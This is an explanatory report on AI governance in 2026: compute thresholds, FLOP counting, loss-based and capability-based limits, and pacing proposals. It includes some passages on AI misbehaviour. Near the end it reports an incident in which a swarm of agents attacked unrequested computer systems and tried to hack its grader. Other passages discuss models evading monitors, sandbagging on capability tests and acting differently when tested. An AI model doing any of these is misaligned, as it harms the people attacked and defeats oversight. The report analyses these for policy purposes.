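backslashN considers this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a dangerous model takes less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters outside monitoring become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A supposed, so a pause could not last as long.

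Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov estimates that the first Fable 5 model took perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, so a developer using them would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. If the abilities that worry governments first appear in models of that class, a cap somewhat below 10^26 would still have prevented them in 2026. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic's statement showed how far off such guesses can be.

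### The dispute over 10^25

For laws that only require reporting, the disclosure means that the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 misses capable models. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

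David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower number, 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 he objected to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his view that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. In November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

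Four days after those remarks, Anthropic's figures showed that at least some frontier models were much closer to the threshold than that. Sacks's point about the future is stronger. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about ten million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and the price will fall. Instead of raising the threshold, legislators can reserve the heavier duties for companies with large revenues, as California does.

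### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Another way to exempt small developers from the rules is to define the threshold relative to the largest model so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a version in which a regulator would look up the largest existing training run at the start of each period, say three months. The rules would then cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute.

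To compare this with fixed thresholds, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each would cover. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90%. The table gives the median results of a thousand simulation runs.

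| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% intervals are wide. For the end of 2028, they run from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, and from 7 to 35 above the relative threshold.

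The gap between 165 models and 15 is so large partly because the totals for fixed thresholds include every model from earlier years, while the relative threshold counts only new ones. The median total above 10^25 rises by 48 during 2028, so a regulator would have about three times as many new models to examine under that fixed threshold as under the relative one, rather than eleven times as many.

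The forecast has been close to the early counts. It estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. Epoch AI's count reached 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace, it would reach about 45 by the end of the year, matching the forecast's median. Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020 to 2023, and all the real counts fell inside its 90% intervals. This test provides weaker support because they had fitted the model to data from the same years.

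Any comparison for 2026 is harder to trust because most laboratories keep their training compute secret and counts rest on outside estimates. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of these estimates wrongly put Claude models above 10^26. The forecast, in contrast, undercounts because it is based on a database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser-known models, especially those far below the frontier.

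A relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady but works poorly as a safety limit. If Sacks is right that the largest models have used about 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. One company could raise the threshold for all its competitors by training a very large model. A model that needed scrutiny last year could drop out of scope this year without having become safer. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever the frontier is, although defenders may have better tools as the frontier advances.

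A limit defined relative to the largest model trained so far does not work as a cap. If no one may train a model larger than the current record, the record stops rising and the limit becomes fixed.

### A filter or a ban

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker objected to the whole approach, arguing that the thresholds governments had chosen lacked scientific support because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. MIRI cites the essay in conceding several weaknesses, including unpredictable gains from post-training and inference and ambiguities in counting FLOP.

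Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts. Heim and Koessler, whom Kumar and Manning cite, argue that compute works as an initial filter, and Pistillo and colleagues give it the same role. A filter can be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins if it catches most of the models that matter and not too many others.

That answers Hooker's objection only where crossing a threshold triggers reporting or tests. Even there the level has to be right, and 10^26 is now too high to catch some models that it should. MIRI would ban training above its threshold, so it has to rely on the argument from caution instead.

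### Who changes the number

Since no starting number will stay right for long, the procedure for revising it matters about as much as the number. Kumar and Manning note that the European Union's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. California's process is slower because changing the law's scope requires a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's definitions by regulation, but legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Instead, starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise legislators on redefining the law's scope, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. By January 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect, a training run of 10^26 FLOP could match one that would have needed between 9 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP when the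 law took effect.

Delay would be a bigger problem in a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, so a single member could block a lower cap, and an unchanged cap would permit more capable models every year as training methods improve. The parties could instead write regular cuts into the treaty, so that stopping them would require consensus. To hold the models' capability constant, the cap would have to fall by about 24% every quarter if methods improve threefold a year, and by about 36% if they improve sixfold.

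Such a schedule cannot continue for long. A cap that starts at 10^24 and falls sixfold a year reaches 10^22 after 2.6 years. Even the small clusters that the draft treaty leaves outside monitored facilities can do that much training within weeks.

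## Counting the compute in a training run

A limit needs a counting rule that lets a developer and an inspector reach roughly the same figure for the same training run. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to count, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips.

### One run counted both ways

The parameter method needs two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European threshold of 10^25 and about six times MIRI's proposed cap.

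The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U its utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves on average. At the conversion used so far (a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation), 16,000 H100-equivalents do 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 11.4 days.

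The parameter formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, and this work grows with the length of the text. The omission rarely matters much. For Llama 3, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation that includes long documents gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

### How the inputs can go wrong

Utilisation is the hardest input for an outsider to guess. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language models. Peak speed depends on the number format. The table shows the hardware method's results for the same 16,000 chips over the same 11.4 days.

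| Peak speed assumed | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (10^15 FLOP/s) | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and two of the six figures exceed the European threshold. A common mistake would be to multiply a utilisation figure measured against the 16-bit peak by the 8-bit peak, which doubles the result. When a run mixes formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which errs towards overcounting.

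Erben and colleagues recommend counting an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format. The European Commission (2025) adopted the same rule in its guidelines on the AI Act. Clusters run faster with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that switches to them from 16-bit can reach a compute limit in half the time.

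The hardware method works unchanged for mixture-of-experts models, but P in the parameter formula should be the number of parameters active for each token. If the 70-billion-parameter model used 14 billion for each token, the run would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and using all 70 billion in the formula would overestimate this fivefold.

A treaty would have to define what counts as an operation before setting a limit. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler arithmetic. For one such design, Erben and colleagues suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, but they derive that number from the energy the arithmetic uses, so the result is no longer a count of operations. Legal definitions also differ. The European Act refers to floating-point operations, whereas the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "integer or floating-point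 operations".

### What belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues would count computation by default if it directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they would count it if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would exclude data preparation, abandoned experiments and the production of data that could train other models equally well.

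The European Commission's guidelines set a broader test, under which developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. California's much shorter definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but gives no further detail.

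| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | California Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, with the model's attempts | Included under the general rule | Included, without detail on attempts |
| Making synthetic data | Excluded if other models could use it | Included unless the data is public | Not specified |
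| Training the larger model used in distillation | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |
| Models merged into one | Shared training once, plus each model's own | Included | Not specified |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Included | Included | Included |

Failed runs are the easiest case in principle. Both European texts treat whatever a company learns from a discarded experiment as knowledge gained by people, and therefore don't count the compute it used. Hardware records don't make this distinction, so a developer using them has to separate the final run from everything else the cluster did. Breakdowns within a successful run matter little. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues estimate that this reduced utilisation by about 1%.

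In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go into generating the data the model learns from. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and 10^11 FLOP training on it. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed 99.8% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search in their count because the moves depended on what the program had learned so far and would have been of little use to another program.

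Language models can be trained on their own attempts at mathematics or programming problems, which are known as rollouts. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six, so writing the 100 answers takes more than three times as much compute as training on the ten. The Commission gives an example with the same proportions for synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. It requires developers to count the compute used to generate all 100 samples, because they needed all of them to find the best ten.

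Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about synthetic data that other models could use. They would treat it like any other dataset, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute used to generate it. UltraFeedback, for example, is a public collection of answers from 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission follows the preamble and counts this compute unless the data is publicly accessible.

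That exception means two developers could train identical models on identical text and report different totals, because one generated the text privately and the other downloaded it. A company that buys private synthetic data may also be unable to find out how much compute was used to make it. Similarly, if a company trains on its chatbot's past conversations, the compute that produced the answers arguably becomes training compute long after customers received those answers.

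Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the larger model performs to produce its guidance, but not those used to train it. The Commission also excludes the larger model's training. However, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as carrying the original model's compute over to smaller versions. If a small model took 10^24 FLOP to train and the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the small model would be well below the European threshold without the larger model's training compute and well above it with that compute included.

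Merging models raises the opposite problem, because adding up their training compute can exaggerate what the merged model can do. Suppose a developer combines ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because combining existing abilities does not necessarily create new ones. They accept that regulators may have to add the components together if developers start to exploit the largest-component rule.

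Fine-tuning by the original developer adds to the running total under all three approaches, but it is less clear how to count fine-tuning by someone else. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of Llama 3's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could add more compute than the European threshold without becoming responsible for the modified model. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 used roughly a quarter as much compute as the pre-training of its base model, so an outside company doing the same work would also have stayed below the one-third limit.

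The Commission chose a proportion so that modifying a small model would be no easier or harder than modifying a large one. That makes sense for dividing paperwork between companies, but a treaty meant to hold capability down needs an absolute limit on further training, like the 10^23 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### When a developer knows, and when it should notify

A developer's estimate of a training run's size improves in stages. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how many chips it could have. One to three months before, it has a design with an approximate number of parameters and tokens. Small test runs two to six weeks before training make the estimate firmer, and in the last days or weeks the developer fixes the configuration and commits the chips.

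Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the company makes that commitment, with fuller reports after training and again when the model is final. In their summary, they recommend a first notice three to four weeks before training, but their detailed timeline puts the commitment, and therefore the notice, no more than two weeks before. The earlier date would give a regulator more time to respond.

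The Commission requires developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it is lower, they must keep a running total for as long as they are developing the model. A model pre-trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP that receives another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning each month would reach the threshold after three months, perhaps when it is already on sale.

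At the standard conversion, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.9 days, so a developer that made its estimate just before starting could finish the run before the two-week deadline for giving notice. That does limited harm under a reporting rule, since the authority still learns about the model. Under a licence or a cap, the developer would need to submit the estimate and wait for an answer before starting.

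California's law covers a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so a company can fall under it before the run reaches that size. But the company doesn't have to report on the new model until it releases it.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the threshold. The drafters of a cap would have to say whether it applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. If they choose the top, developers could plan to use no more than about 77% of the cap.

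Continuous training makes this harder, because a company that keeps updating one model may never have an obvious starting date. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company should give notice once it commits to a programme that will cross the threshold within a set period, though somebody would still have to choose that period.

### Checking a declared figure

An outsider can test a declaration by comparing the two methods. Suppose a developer declares the 70-billion-parameter run at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but according to records it used 16,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have done about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The two figures are consistent only if utilisation was about 15%, below the usual range, or if the chips spent much of the month on something else. The inspector can then ask the developer about the gap, and there may be a good explanation, such as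 a long series of experiments.

Electricity use provides another check on the declared run. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the chips and servers should have used 4.4 GWh. A meter reading of 12 GWh would support the 30-day figure.

This comparison can be circular. Developers often calculate utilisation by taking the number of tokens processed per second, multiplying it by six times the number of parameters, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they put that utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the chips' speed cancels out and only the parameter formula remains. The two results will agree even if the developer has misstated the size of the model. A useful check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters in the chips.

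Chip counters can show a higher total than the developer declared, even when the developer has reported correctly. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and the Commission lets them leave this repeated work out of the declared total. If a run repeats every prediction step once, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more than declared.

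If the methods differ by more than a factor of two, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the underlying records. Across the 23 models mentioned above, the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and an earlier comparison found a maximum of about two. Erben and colleagues give a factor of more than ten as their example of an implausible gap. That is too lenient for a cap, since the European and Californian thresholds are themselves only a factor of ten apart.

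Erben and colleagues would resolve ordinary differences between two estimates by taking an average. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ, in its annex. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so the choice of average would decide whether the model exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

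Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores and investigate any model that seems too good for its declared compute. This needs no confidential information, but it would cast suspicion on efficient companies, because outsiders can easily overestimate how much compute they used.

All these checks depend partly on information the developer provides. Companies guard the size of their models and datasets more closely than their chip use, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if a regulator can have only one. They also advise accepting averages for the whole cluster, because with 100,000 chips a piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and a separate log for each chip would give inspectors too much detail. Even if the methods agreed perfectly, the developer could have falsified both sets of figures, which is why treaty proposals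 also include inspections inside data centres.

### Why one total describes less than it used to

As post-training grows, a single compute total becomes a poorer summary of how a developer made a model, and even a very small stage can change how well the model performs. Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3 by the research institute AllenAI, went through a stage that taught it to prefer the better of two answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the original training compute and too little to show in a total rounded to two digits. It raised the model's average test score slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

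One of Erben and colleagues' own rules would make this harder to notice. To reduce paperwork, developers could leave minor activities out of their detailed accounts if these together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for them. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is slightly more than the typical error left after averaging the two methods. That makes sense for measurement, but DeepSeek used only about 20% of R1's compute to produce a large improvement in reasoning, so the threshold for a detailed account should be much lower for post-training than for routine work.

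Declarations would be more informative if they gave separate figures for pre-training, later updates and generating training material. Regulators could then compare companies that had counted differently, and recalculate old totals if the rules changed.

The count would still leave out inference after release. Many models now answer better if they first write out a long chain of reasoning, or if they produce several answers and choose among them. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to write 500 tokens and 7 × 10^15 to write 50,000. It may solve problems with the longer answer that it fails with the shorter one, but its training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases. Erben and colleagues exclude this computation from the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished the model. That is reasonable for a rule about training, but the regulator then has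 to judge the model without knowing how much computation users will run it with.

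## Limiting something other than training compute

Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training still made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025). In late 2026, researchers and company leaders proposed limits on other things, including how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, how much of a company's compute goes into research on stronger models, and how soon a new model may help build the next one.

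### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from one simple process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare, and eventually limit, how well their models predict. The measure is pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(q)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and q is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

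OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

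Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would set a concrete milestone for this. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. The essay leaves the industry to choose the level.

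There may be little time to choose it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, a group that tests frontier models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. At the later rate, it would then cross Pachocki's whole window in under seven weeks.

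Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence that pre-training has not plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI may also have failed to correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a drop that began in 2026.

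A large advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that the limit still works when training becomes more efficient. If a company learns to train the same model with a sixth of the compute, it can then build a much better model under a compute cap, but not under a loss limit. This is true whether people or AI systems found the better method. Developers would also know roughly what loss to expect before they started a large run.

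Choosing the level is no easier than it is for compute, though. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, mainly that it measures only pre-training. To show this, he compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

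| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

Large-scale reinforcement learning raised o3's score 22 points above GPT-4o's at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which had the best pre-training of the four models, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum.

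Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can very easily make its loss look worse. The third is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks where a model practises and earns rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could do harm, which is a more serious problem than being incomplete.

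*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pre-training, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If secret frontier models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably respond by putting more effort into post-training, which would make the real effect smaller.

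That is close to the earlier estimate that a compute cap that never changes would leave progress at 42% to 54% of its previous pace. The two estimates measure progress on different scales, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Comparing companies and catching cheats

Companies cannot compare their losses directly, because each measures loss on its own data and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 330, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.61. Proportionally, this difference is about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

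Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the threshold. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, because an auditor can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group).

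Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, companies would gain by scoring worse under a loss limit, so they must not know the test text well enough to train a model to do badly on it. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any normal text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once, but a company could find subtler tricks.

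One of these is overconfidence. A cautious model might rank the right token first 90% of the time, with a probability of 0.6, and give it a probability of 0.3 the rest of the time. Its loss would be 0.58. A bolder model might rank the right token first 95% of the time, with a probability of 0.9, but give it a probability of only one in a million the rest of the time. The bolder model is right more often, but its loss would be 0.79, so it would look much safer under the limit. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model.

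Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes out. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have good technical reasons for a choice that could also change the loss, such as training its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. The auditors would need access to some of the company's most closely guarded secrets.

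### Progress that builds up unused

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's plan, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down.

Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. Companies could not use these methods to pretrain a better model, but would have them ready. At the rates of improvement given earlier, a company that waited a year could resume with a jump equivalent to three to six times more compute. It could also break the limit and catch up quickly, or a spy could pass the methods to a country that had never accepted the limit.

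Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would delay dangerous models. The stored-up progress makes the limit harmful overall only if the later burst does more harm than the delay does good, and the parties could soften that burst by lifting the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pre-training methods, as MIRI's draft treaty does. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build smarter AI despite the limit.

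Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, objects to tying the end of the limit to a safety milestone. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts anyone will find out soon. The parties might then have to either keep the limit indefinitely or end it on weak evidence.

### Limits based on measured capability

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after post-training (on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results for models that only the companies can use.

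This kind of limit counts improvements from every stage of training, so o3 would reach it before GPT-4.5. Better methods don't make it obsolete, because the score reflects them. The test of evading monitors also comes closest to the danger that Pachocki's milestone addresses. Under that test, a regulator could allow a very capable model if its developers could reliably monitor it.

Developers can't plan for a capability score as they can for loss or FLOP. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the problem to multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will pick it if the other 60% is split evenly among three wrong answers, but not if one wrong answer gets 45%. Forecasting the score requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer, as well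 as the right one, changes with scale. A company could therefore discover that a model is over the limit only after training it.

The abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A limit based on tests of these abilities would give companies another reason to make their models underperform. And if a model can tell that it is being tested, its failure to evade a monitor is weak evidence that it cannot.

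### Limits on compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes letting companies train models of any size but restricting the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable. This would limit the experiments researchers use to discover better methods, so far fewer of those methods would build up unused. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

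Under the plan, a company logs everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For research jobs it also includes the code and datasets, and for inference it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into later training. The log links related jobs, so an auditor can trace a research agent to the experiments it launched. It also contains transcripts of conversations, except where the company has promised customers not to keep them.

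The company then converts the chip-hours to H100-equivalents and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first include it in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

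In their example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces results used in training. It spends another 19% purely on serving customers and 4% on classifiers that look for misuse. Under pacing, the research share falls to 20% and the share serving customers rises to 51%.

Research compute would fall by a factor of 3.3, but it could then grow with the company's total compute, because the rule limits only the share used for research. If total compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry, research compute would return to its old level in about ten months. That would still be far less than the company would have had without the limit, but regulators who wanted to hold research compute steady would have to keep cutting the share. The company could also switch its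 chips back to research very quickly if the agreement collapsed.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress even if companies relabel their projects, and that experts can apply consistently. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both aims, but then companies could not move compute to safety work or to serving customers. They therefore allow exceptions, though they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up. They would drop the exception for safety research or product development if such work proved too hard to judge.

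Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic procedure would fail against a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even against such a company. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 20% might be using 26%, or 30% more than the limit allows. That excess seems tolerable compared with a cut from 66% to 20%, but the 6% comes from reasoning about how auditing would work, not from a trial.

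Anthropic already publishes figures on how it allocates compute, along with measures of how much AI research its models do and how well people oversee its agents. It wants embedded evaluators to monitor these numbers.

### A wait between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the cycle in which each model helps build its successor. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems do more of the development work. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

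The September plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators.

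*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

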